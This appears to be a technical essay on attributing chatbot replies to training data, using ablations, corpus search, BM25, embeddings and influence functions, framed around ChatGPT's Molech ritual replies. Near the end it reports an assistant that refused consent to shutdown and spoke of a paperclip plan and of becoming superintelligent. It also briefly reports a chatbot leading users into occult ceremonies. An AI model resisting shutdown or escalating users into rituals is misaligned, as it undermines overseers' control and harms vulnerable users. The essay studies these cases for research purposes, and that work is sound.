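With three runs of each kind, the standard error is 1.63 points, so the 3-point difference is 1.8 standard errors. With ten, the standard error falls to 0.89 points and the difference is 3.4 standard errors. If researchers have to estimate the spread from the runs themselves, a difference this large would appear by chance about 14% of the time with three runs, but less than 0.5% of the time with ten.

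Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. Researchers need about eight runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect at the usual 5% threshold, and about 64 for a 1-point effect. Scoring more conversations can't replace these runs, because ten thousand conversations with one model give a very precise rate for that model but don't measure how much the rate would differ in the next model trained on the same data.

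Pairing the runs can reduce the noise. If the two models in each pair share their starting parameters and document order, their scores may rise and fall together, which cancels some of the noise in the difference between them. With three pairs and a correlation of 0.5 between paired scores, the same 3-point difference would be 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.8. The cancellation is never perfect. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated a run with the same starting point, data and data order, which they attribute to splitting the work across processors.

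Another way to save runs is to use random subsets, as Zhang and colleagues did, but of clusters instead of documents. Each run would include or leave out each of the five candidate clusters at random. In 40 runs, every cluster would be present in about 20 and absent from the rest, so each run would provide evidence about all five. Enough runs would also show whether either of two clusters can make up for the absence of the other.

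### A full ablation, on grammar

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran an ablation with most of these features, though they studied grammar rather than conversation. They tested 15 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

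They trained five models of 67 million parameters, which differed only in their starting parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon and model, they used influence functions to rank the training sentences by how much they supported the correct preferences. They used hand-written rules to set aside sentences that contained the phenomenon itself, then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Then they trained a new model from the same starting parameters, on the remaining sentences in the same order, and tested it on pairs they hadn't used for the ranking.

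For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences matched for length and word frequency. In another set of runs, they removed the 60,000 sentences that best matched the vocabulary of the test pairs according to BM25, a standard search formula. Four of the phenomena show the range of results:

| Phenomenon | Accuracy with all data | Random sentences removed | Best vocabulary matches removed | Most influential sentences removed |
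|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subjects and their verbs | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| "This" or "these" with a noun | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

For every phenomenon and in all five models, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Averaged over the models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points across phenomena, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those of another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3.

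Dai and colleagues tested the overall result with a sign-flip test. If the choice of sentences made no difference, each of the five models would be equally likely to do better or worse than its control, giving 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The observed pattern was the most extreme, so p = 1/32, or about 0.03. With five pairs, this test can't produce a smaller p-value, however large the effect.

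For most phenomena, removing the vocabulary matches did no more harm than removing random sentences. The influential sentences often shared some of the test sentences' structure instead. By analogy, a cluster built from words like "sigil" and "altar" could miss influential text, because a model might learn to lead a user from one ceremony to the next from text that has the same step-by-step structure but never mentions the occult.

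Forgetting a rule does not fully explain the largest drops. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that scores 6.3% prefers the wrong sentence almost every time. The drops tended to be larger where the original models were weaker, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, in those cases, the removal may only have shifted preferences among sentences built from the same few templates. They also point out that ranking sentences one by one can miss groups of redundant sentences that matter only together.

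The whole study involved 275 models and about 5,700 H100-hours, with a median of 23 hours per model. Computing the influence scores took 190 hours on less powerful processors. Training one model at the scale of Tice and colleagues' runs would take more than three times the study's 5,700 hours.

### From small models to large ones

A 67-million-parameter model can't hold much of a conversation, so it matters whether ablations in small models predict what would happen in large ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets and measured their loss on six kinds of test text. The datasets that gave low losses in small models generally did so in the largest ones too, even when the small models used 175 times less computation. The smallest models, which used 370 times less, were less reliable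 predictors on two question-answering tests. On some tests, small models' losses helped predict those of large models even though the small models' answers were no better than guesses.

Magnusson and colleagues tested whether developers can use small models to choose between datasets for a larger one. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, including versions of one collection with its Reddit posts or its code removed. When they compared two datasets using models of 150 million parameters, the dataset that produced the better model also did so at 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. Results on some benchmarks were hard to predict from models of any smaller size. The probability a model gave to the correct answers was often a better predictor than the share of questions it got right, because that probability changes gradually even when the model is still getting most questions wrong.

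Training settings can also reverse a result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared two versions of the same dataset in a 125-million-parameter model, and a slight increase in the learning rate (the size of each training step) changed which version came out ahead. They explain this with an approximation for a single step:

change in test loss ≈ −η (g_test · g_train) + (η²/2) g_trainᵀ H g_train

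Here η is the learning rate, g_test and g_train are the gradients of the loss on the test and training text, and H is the Hessian of the test loss, which describes its curvature. When η is tiny, the ranking depends on how well the two gradients align, but at ordinary learning rates the curvature term can outweigh this alignment. With a very small learning rate, the rankings of 23 datasets from the small model had a correlation above 0.95 with those from a carefully tuned model of 1 billion parameters.

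This is encouraging for small experiments, but it concerns only losses and benchmark scores in models of at most 1 billion parameters. Most of the datasets also differed from each other far more than a copy of the web would differ from the same copy without its occult manuals. A sensible compromise would be to start by measuring the difference in log-probability between a ritual-style reply and a plain one, which is possible even with a small model, and to test full conversations only in a few larger models.

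### Why outsiders can't test ChatGPT this way

Nadkarni and colleagues say that to repeat part of a training run, a researcher needs saved versions of the model, the internal state of the training algorithm for each one, and the data in its original order. Only fully open models such as OLMo come with all of this. Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's training text, so they can't remove a cluster from it or even check that the cluster was there. They would also need OpenAI's post-training data and methods to turn the retrained model into a comparable chatbot.

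OpenAI could run the experiment, but it would be very expensive. Outsiders could run it on an open model if that model responds to questions about Molech with initiations often enough to measure. Their results would show whether occult manuals or game fiction can cause such replies, but not whether those texts caused the replies that The Atlantic's journalists received.

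## Searching the training text for matching passages

Outsiders can search for a suspected source in several very large public collections of web text, or corpora, where looking up a phrase takes seconds. They can't retrain ChatGPT with that source removed.

### Looking up an exact phrase

Reading trillions of tokens from start to finish for every query would be far too slow. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid this with a suffix array, which lists every position in a corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For a toy corpus that consists of the words "blood and fire and blood", the sorted list is

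1. and blood
2. and fire and blood
3. blood
4. blood and fire and blood
5. fire and blood

All the entries that begin with a given phrase are next to each other, so a program can count them by finding the first and last, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. Even with 5 trillion entries, this takes only about 42 halvings. The infini-gram search engine covers four open corpora with about that many tokens in total. In one with 1.4 trillion tokens, it counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

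*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed version that is slower but covers 46 terabytes of text, including three web crawls that the organisation Common Crawl made between January and March 2025. These crawls are useful here because they predate July 2025, when the Molech conversations became news. A later crawl would probably contain ChatGPT's phrases only because journalists had quoted them.

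An exact search misses even small variations in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens of web text, contains "olympics gold medalist" 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. The paper's search tool allows similar words and small insertions and deletions, so a single query finds both phrases, usually in under 0.3 seconds. A search for "Gate of the Devourer" could also find "Gates of the Devourer" or perhaps "Gate of the Destroyer". But the tool compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

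### Tracing a whole reply with OLMoTrace

With these tools, the user has to choose which phrase to look up. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, checks a whole reply automatically. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, including the post-training data. The paper *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works.

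The program first finds the longest passages of the reply that appear word for word in the training data. A passage can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, and it can't begin or end in the middle of a word. For each position in the reply, the program looks up all the text from there onwards in the suffix array. The search ends where that text would be in the alphabetical order, even though the full text is almost never in the training data. One of the two entries next to that place has the longest beginning in common with the text from the reply.

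Most of these passages are ordinary phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps only the most unusual ones. It scores each passage by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

score = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

A low score means that a passage is long, contains rare words, or both. Suppose, for illustration, that "gate" makes up 1 in 50,000 words, "of" 1 in 40, "the" 1 in 20 and "devourer" 1 in 10 million. If each word is one token, "gate of the devourer" scores 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. "At the end of the" might score 6 × 10⁻¹¹, over 20,000 times higher, despite being longer. OLMoTrace keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of the reply, starting with the lowest scores.

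The program retrieves up to ten documents for each passage it keeps, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents, then ranks the documents by the words they share with the user's prompt and the reply. In a test on 98 conversations with replies averaging 458 tokens, finding the passages and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as being on the right topic and the rest as too general or about something else.

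Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the reply or as evidence that it is true. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found them in fan fiction about hobbits. The line is also in the first *Hobbit* film, so the fan fiction may be only one of many training documents that contain it.

Changing a few names can also hide a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many other files shared. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on mean reciprocal rank. This measure gives each query 100 points if the true source is ranked first, 50 if second, 33 if third,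 and so on, then averages the results. Similarly, if ChatGPT adapted a published invocation by replacing another god's name with Molech's, an exact search might find only fragments of it.

### What a lookup of the Molech phrases could establish

Two obvious phrases to look up are "Gate of the Devourer" and "Reverent Bleeding Scroll", the name of a PDF that ChatGPT offered to create, according to an excerpt from The Atlantic in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Gives Instructions for Dangerous Pagan Rituals and Devil Worship*. Neither phrase seems to have a published count, but anyone could look them up through the public web interfaces for infini-gram and its compressed version.

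A match in a crawl that predates the conversations would show that the phrase already existed, and the surrounding text would show whether it came from a game, a novel or a book of rituals. "Reverent Bleeding Scroll" is odd enough that even one match would be worth investigating. "Gate of the Devourer" sounds like stock fantasy, so a match would be less surprising. A researcher could estimate how common such names are by searching for a hundred similar ones that ChatGPT didn't use, such as "Door of the Ravager". If thirty of those appeared in the corpus, a match for ChatGPT's phrase would be weak evidence of where the phrase came from.

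A search with no matches shows only that the corpus doesn't contain the phrase in that spelling. ChatGPT's training data could include books, licensed material or web pages that the open corpora lack. Only OpenAI could search the actual data. If the phrase were missing there too, the model couldn't have copied it word for word from the training text, but that text could still have influenced it, since a model trained on many passages that mention gates and many that mention devourers can combine the two.

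Counts also need to be compared with those for rival sources. Suppose a corpus has 20 million words of Warhammer text, in which a phrase appears 40 times, and 600 million words of other fantasy fiction, in which it appears 300 times. (These numbers are invented.) The phrase is four times as frequent in the Warhammer text, at 2 uses per million words compared with 0.5, so it is evidence for Warhammer. But there is thirty times as much of the other fiction. If that makes the starting odds 1 to 30, then

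odds after = (1 ÷ 30) × 4 = 4 ÷ 30

which is the same as the ratio of the raw counts, 40 to 300. The other fiction is still the more likely source. An investigator who searched only Warhammer pages would find 40 matches and could easily conclude the opposite. The starting odds would be different if something else in the conversation had already pointed to the game.

### Ranking documents by the words they share

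A reply may resemble a document without sharing any distinctive phrase. BM25, the formula that Dai and colleagues used to match vocabulary, ignores the order of words and ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain, giving rare words more weight. In a common version, the score of document d for query q is

score(q, d) = Σ_w IDF(w) · f(w, d)(k + 1) ÷ [f(w, d) + k(1 − b + b·|d| ÷ L)]

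where the sum runs over the words w in the query, f(w, d) is the number of times w appears in the document, |d| is the document's length and L is the average length. The constants k and b are often set to 1.2 and 0.75. They limit how much a document gains from repeating a word or from being long. The weight for rarity is

IDF(w) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)]

if n of the N documents contain the word.

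For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 documents contain "gate" and only three contain "devourer". The weights are then 2.3 for "gate" and 5.7 for "devourer". If all the documents are of average length, the query "gate devourer" gives these scores:

| Document | Uses of "gate" | Uses of "devourer" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden catalogue | 5 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Monster story | 0 | 1 | 5.7 |
| Rite called "Gate of the Devourer" | 1 | 1 | 8.0 |
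| News report about a dog called Devourer that jumped a gate | 1 | 1 | 8.0 |

The formula sensibly gives one use of the rare word more weight than five uses of the common one, but it can't distinguish a passage about the rite from one about the runaway dog.

This also happens with real text. In an example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), BM25 searched for the source of a claim about a company's audience. The first result supported the claim, the second contradicted it and the third was unrelated. BM25 also did much worse when the wording was paraphrased. If the query were one of the Molech replies, a sermon against blood offerings might rank as highly as a manual for making them.

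### Searching by meaning

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that researchers can use to group similar documents, can also help to find text that uses different words. A search program computes an embedding a for the reply and an embedding b for each document, then ranks the documents by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A search using this measure could match a passage about a bloodletting ceremony to a reply that described the same acts in other words. It could also return a lot of text that is only about the same subject.

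In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how often such searches find a known source. They wrote 3,537 fake encyclopedia articles with the help of language models and trained nine open chat models on the articles and rewritten versions of them. They asked the chat models questions about the articles and searched for the source of each answer. Some of the documents were decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but not the facts needed for the answer.

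The researchers tried eleven search methods, most of them based on embeddings. Even the best method for each model and type of question put a correct document in the top ten only 55.7% of the time for plain questions, 42.9% for questions asked as part of a role-play, and 12.0% for indirect questions. A ranking model they trained on answers with known sources did better, at 77.2%, 62.5% and 17.7%. We don't know the sources of mystical replies, so it would be hard to train such a model for them. The real web is also far larger than this collection, which gives a search many more chances to return the wrong document.

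### When word search beat gradients

BM25 is simple, but it has been hard to beat at finding the sources of facts. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) trained a language model further on sentences from Wikipedia summaries. They selected facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, then tested whether different methods could find the sentences that stated each fact.

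BM25, which doesn't use the model at all, had a mean reciprocal rank of 77.6. The best result for TracIn, a method that compares the gradients of the training text and the test question, was 62.4. Embeddings from the model itself reached 64.3, and combining them with TracIn gave 67.7. The gradient and embedding methods lost even though the researchers had made the task easier by having them rank only a small set of candidates. (By a different measure, recall in the top ten, the combined method and BM25 were about equal.)

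The result depended on shared words. In a second test, which used made-up facts, the researchers varied the names, so "entity-4" in one place might be "IV-entity" in another. BM25 scored 87.7, while TracIn scored 100 and embeddings 99.6. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) also compared BM25 with TrackStar, a newer gradient method.

The first test also suits BM25 because a sentence counted as a true source if it stated the right fact, and sentences that state the same fact tend to share words. In the Molech conversations, ChatGPT turned a question into an initiation over several messages, and no single sentence states that behaviour. BM25's success at tracing facts is therefore weak evidence that it could trace grandiose escalation.

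### Resemblance is not cause

Dai and colleagues showed in their ablation on grammar that the text with the most similar vocabulary often isn't the text that matters, and even a perfect match may have little effect if the training data contains many copies of it. If ChatGPT assembled a ceremony from scripture, horror fiction and self-help, each source might match only a few common phrases, even though the sources together supplied the whole ceremony. Matches in open corpora are also uncertain evidence about ChatGPT, because OpenAI may have removed some of the matching pages before training or repeated others many times.

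Search is still a good place to start. A lookup takes very little compute compared with retraining a model, and anyone can open the matching documents and judge whether the resemblance is real. If most matches for a set of ritual replies came from one kind of text that nobody had suspected, that would be a good reason to add it to the clusters to remove before retraining.

The developers of OLMo have already used search in a similar way. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, describes how the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 told users that its knowledge ended in August 2023, though its pretraining data ended in December 2022. The team used OLMoTrace to find the false date in post-training examples, and removed text about knowledge cutoffs from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. Liu doesn't report a comparison of that model trained with and without the text, which would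 be needed to confirm the cause. Still, the search led the team to a small set of examples that they could easily remove, from a stage of training that a search of web pages alone would have missed.

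## Influence functions at the scale of language models

An influence function uses the gradients of the trained model to estimate how much a training document contributed to a reply. Statisticians devised the method in the 1970s, and researchers applied it to deep learning in 2017.

### From a training document to a reply

Suppose a developer trains a model on N documents, z₁ to z_N. Let θ be the model's parameters and L(z, θ) its loss on document z. In the simplest case, training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss

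J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

If we give one document z a little extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to 1/N is the same as adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N is the same as removing z.

The next step is to work out how far the parameters move. At the new minimum, the slope of the weighted loss is zero for every parameter:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, a list of the slopes for all the parameters. After a small move Δθ away from θ*, ∇J is roughly H Δθ, because it was zero at θ* and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of J, describes how fast the slopes change. Substituting this and solving for the move gives

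Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. A document with extra weight pulls the parameters towards values that predict it better. They move furthest in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, since the other documents resist least there.

Finally, let f(θ) be the thing we want to explain, such as the log-probability of a reply. Multiplying its gradient by the move gives the change in f:

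Δf ≈ −ε ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The influence of z on f is everything that multiplies ε, including the minus sign. If the influence is positive, adding copies of the document makes the reply more likely and so lowers its loss, which is minus its log-probability. The difference in log-probability between a ritual-style reply and a plain one would also work as f.

### A toy case with four numbers

Take a "model" with a single parameter θ that has to fit the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with loss L(z, θ) = ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ* = 4. To predict what happens without the 10, we need the gradient of its loss, which is 4 − 10 = −6, the Hessian, which is 1, and ε, which is −1/4. So

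Δθ ≈ −(−1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

The formula predicts a new estimate of 2.5. But the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

The prediction is too small because the formula uses the Hessian of the full dataset. Removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, so the mean moves further than the formula predicts. When k of N points are removed, the predicted change in a mean is (N − k)/N of the true change, which is 75% here and 99.9999% for one document in a million. If we removed both the 3 and the 10, the formula would predict −1.25, half of the true −2.5.

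Let a test value of 1 represent the reply. Its loss, ½(θ − 1)², has a gradient of 3 at θ = 4, so the predicted change in the loss is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. The loss actually falls from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4.

### Replacing the Hessian

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and the compute needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Older methods avoid computing the inverse by approximating H⁻¹∇f in small steps. They can need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient, and must be rerun for each reply.

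Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for large models at the AI company Anthropic. They replaced H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a simplified version that never has negative curvature, and λI adds a small positive number, the damping, so that an inverse always exists. They then approximated G with a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which has three steps:

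1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that G splits into one block per layer.
2. Approximate each block with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, as if inputs and gradients were independent.
3. Find the main directions (eigenvectors) of the two matrices and measure how much the model's gradients really vary along each combination of them.

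A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its exact block has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 21 million numbers instead. Inverting the approximation then takes only one division in each direction.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptrons, which contain most of a language model's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that leaving out the attention layers in a very small model lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52, a noticeable loss that still left most of the signal.

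Plain gradient similarity takes less compute because it drops the Hessian and compares ∇f with ∇L directly, by dot product or cosine similarity. The dot product often works badly, because a long or repetitive document can have a large gradient and so score highly for almost any reply. When Grosse and colleagues tried it, the top-scoring passages had no noticeable relationship to the replies.

TrackStar, the method that *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduced, is a compromise. For a document or a reply z, it computes

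g(z) = R^(−½) P [∇L(z, θ) ÷ √V]

and scores each document by the cosine similarity between its g and the reply's. Dividing by √V, which records the typical size of each parameter's gradient during training, stops a few parameters from dominating. P is a random projection that compresses billions of numbers to 65,536. R plays the part of the Hessian and also reduces the weight of whatever a set of test questions has in common, such as a shared template. Cosine similarity then removes the advantage of documents with large gradients.

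With EK-FAC, researchers have to recompute the gradients of all the candidate documents for each new batch of replies. TrackStar's gradients are compressed enough to store on disk, so tracing another reply only requires comparing it with the stored gradients. For a collection of 365 million passages, these took up 87 terabytes.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that there is one best set of parameters, training reaches it, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that large neural networks have many solutions, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Damping makes the calculation possible but changes what the result means.

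Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why influence estimates often disagree with real retraining. They identified five sources of the difference:

- Retraining usually starts from the original random parameters, while the formula describes a move from the finished ones.
- Damping penalises moves away from the finished parameters.
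- If training stopped early, a retrained model may differ mainly because it has trained for longer.
- The formula approximates a curve with a straight line.
- The method for handling the inverse is inexact.

The starting point, damping and early stopping accounted for most of the difference. The straight line and the inexact inverse mattered much less. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula is a good approximation of another quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. In the notation above, it is the set of parameters that minimises

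(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the finished parameters, whether or not training had converged. Dᵢ measures how far the predictions on document i have moved from those of the finished model, and the last term measures how far the parameters have moved. So the formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model, one that makes it better or worse at predicting z while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

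They tested this on five image classifiers by removing one training example at a time. Across the classifiers, the correlation between the estimated and true changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from the original starting point, from −0.28 to 0.51 for further training from the finished parameters, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the new quantity. The individual correlations are imprecise because each network had only 20 removals, but the gap is too consistent to be due to chance. For logistic regression, a simple model that meets the assumptions, the estimates matched retraining well.

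The distinction matters for the Molech conversations. Suppose an occult manual has a high influence on a ritual-style reply. Nudging the finished model away from the manual would make the reply less likely. But a model trained without the manual might still give a similar reply, because it could have learned the same habit from horror fiction. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training, and they tested EK-FAC against this new quantity instead of retraining.

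Removing a whole source cluster is a bigger change than the formula was designed for. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples. Still, Dai and colleagues' ablation on grammar showed that influence scores can find groups of documents that matter in retraining.

### Following the whole training run

Unrolling methods avoid the assumption that training has converged. They calculate how a small change in a document's weight would carry through each step of the actual training run. For simple gradient descent with one document per step, let dₜ be the movement of the parameters by step t, per unit of extra weight on z. Then

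dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) dₜ − ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ)

where ηₜ is the learning rate, Hₜ is the Hessian for the document in that step, I is the identity matrix, and the last term appears only in steps that train on z. The timing of a document can therefore matter. With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step keeps 90% of the movement, so after 50 steps only 0.5% is left. The standard formula looks only at the finished model and gives the same answer whether the document came first or last.

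Doing this exactly for a long training run takes a great deal of computation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) proposes an approximation called SOURCE that takes less. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE divides the run into segments and assumes that gradients and curvature have stable statistics within each one.

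*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so only the choice of documents can change the model. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and retraining. MAGIC's predicted losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the true losses, while existing methods did no better than guessing. For a small image classifier, the correlations were 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for existing methods.

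These results show that the straight-line approximation can work very well when the derivative is right. But MAGIC needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures don't. It also has to work back through the whole training run for each reply. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops a way to handle many replies at once. The Gemma test used instruction data and random subsets, so we can't judge from it how well MAGIC would predict the effect of removing every occult manual from pretraining.

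### What the large runs found

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Computing gradients for the entire pretraining corpus would have taken as much computation as pretraining itself, so for most experiments they scanned a sample of at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. They kept compressed gradients for all the replies in memory, so they could compute each passage's gradient once and use it for many replies.

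They also tried ranking the corpus with a variant of BM25 and computing influence only for the top 10,000 passages. This takes much less compute, but it can miss the most interesting cases, in which an influential passage shares few words with the reply.

Influence was spread over many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage to the training data would multiply the reply's probability by e, or about 2.7. For the eight replies plotted for the largest model, no passage had an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. If ChatGPT's replies about Molech follow the same pattern, a list of the ten most influential pages would explain little of them, and adding up the influence of whole clusters of pages would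 be more useful.

Word order within a passage also affected its influence. Grosse and colleagues invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff and wrote passages that stated it in different ways. The passages had a strong influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff" only if the name came after the description. By analogy, a page that describes a ceremony and then names Molech might have little influence on a reply that starts from the name. However, this finding is about influence estimates, and full training might generalise in ways that they don't capture.

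Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare answers to factual questions with solutions to simple mathematical problems. They studied two Cohere Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million passages (2.5 billion tokens) by influence for 80 questions per model. The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

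The passages that influenced answers to the mathematical problems often showed how to solve a similar problem. For questions about the slope of a line, they included code and formulas for calculating slopes, and a passage that influenced the answer to one question tended to influence answers to others of the same type. Most of the factual questions did not share influential passages in this way. ChatGPT's tendency to lead users from one ceremony to the next could likewise come from step-by-step text on other subjects.

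Ruis and colleagues checked their method by retraining GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then repeated the fine-tuning without 300 of the examples. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 22.15 after random removals, 22.45 after removals chosen by gradient similarity and 23.05 after removals chosen by EK-FAC. Compared with random removal, EK-FAC's choices therefore raised perplexity about three times as much as gradient similarity's. The researchers couldn't run this check on pretraining. They also acknowledge that their sample might have missed rare documents with a large influence on the mathematical problems.

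The TrackStar study trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens, and searched all of C4, rather than a sample, for the sources of 5,415 facts. It scored each method in two ways. Mean reciprocal rank measures whether a method finds text that supports the fact. To measure influence, the study trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the fact's probability, averaged over the top ten passages.

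| Method | Finding supporting text (mean reciprocal rank) | Average increase in the fact's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.7 | 0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 63.6 | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.3 | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 25.2 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 33.8 | 2.11% |

BM25 was twice as good as TrackStar at finding text that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the fact's probability two and a half times as much. Both gradient similarity methods in the table divide by √V, so cosine similarity came close to TrackStar with only one more correction. The influence test favours gradient methods, because a single training step moves the model roughly along the passage's gradient. The test measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out from the start.

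Some of the influential passages only made the model more likely to guess the right answer. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top result was about a professor with the same first name. Others were noise, such as a gaming podcast for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit. A top-ranked page for a Molech reply could similarly just make the word "gate" more likely, so it would be sensible to look for patterns across many replies.

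### The closest precedent for mystical replies

Nobody seems to have published an attribution run on mystical or spiritual replies. The closest equivalent is the part of Grosse and colleagues' study where an early version of Anthropic's assistant seemed to play a character. In one conversation, a user asked the assistant whether it consented to being shut down. It refused and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning.

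For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, learns that its crew must leave. The second was about a man near death in a desert. The common theme was a wish to survive.

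In two other conversations, the assistant described a plan to make as many paperclips as possible and a goal of becoming superintelligent. For the largest model, almost all the influential passages were articles about the dangers of powerful AI. One passage that influenced the paperclip reply discussed the possible "awakening" of machines. Its influence was 0.075, so another copy of it in the training data would make that reply about 8% more likely.

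Another conversation is a better test of register. A user claimed to have a condition that made true statements read as false, and asked for false information about the prime minister of Canada. The assistant replied that it was Justin Bieber, who had made Nickelback the official government band. The smaller model's 50 most influential passages all contained keywords from the exchange, such as "Nickelback". The largest model's included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. For the largest model, influence functions apparently connected a comic reply to comic writing without relying on shared names. If this also worked for grandiose replies, influence functions could find sources that a search for "Molech" would miss.

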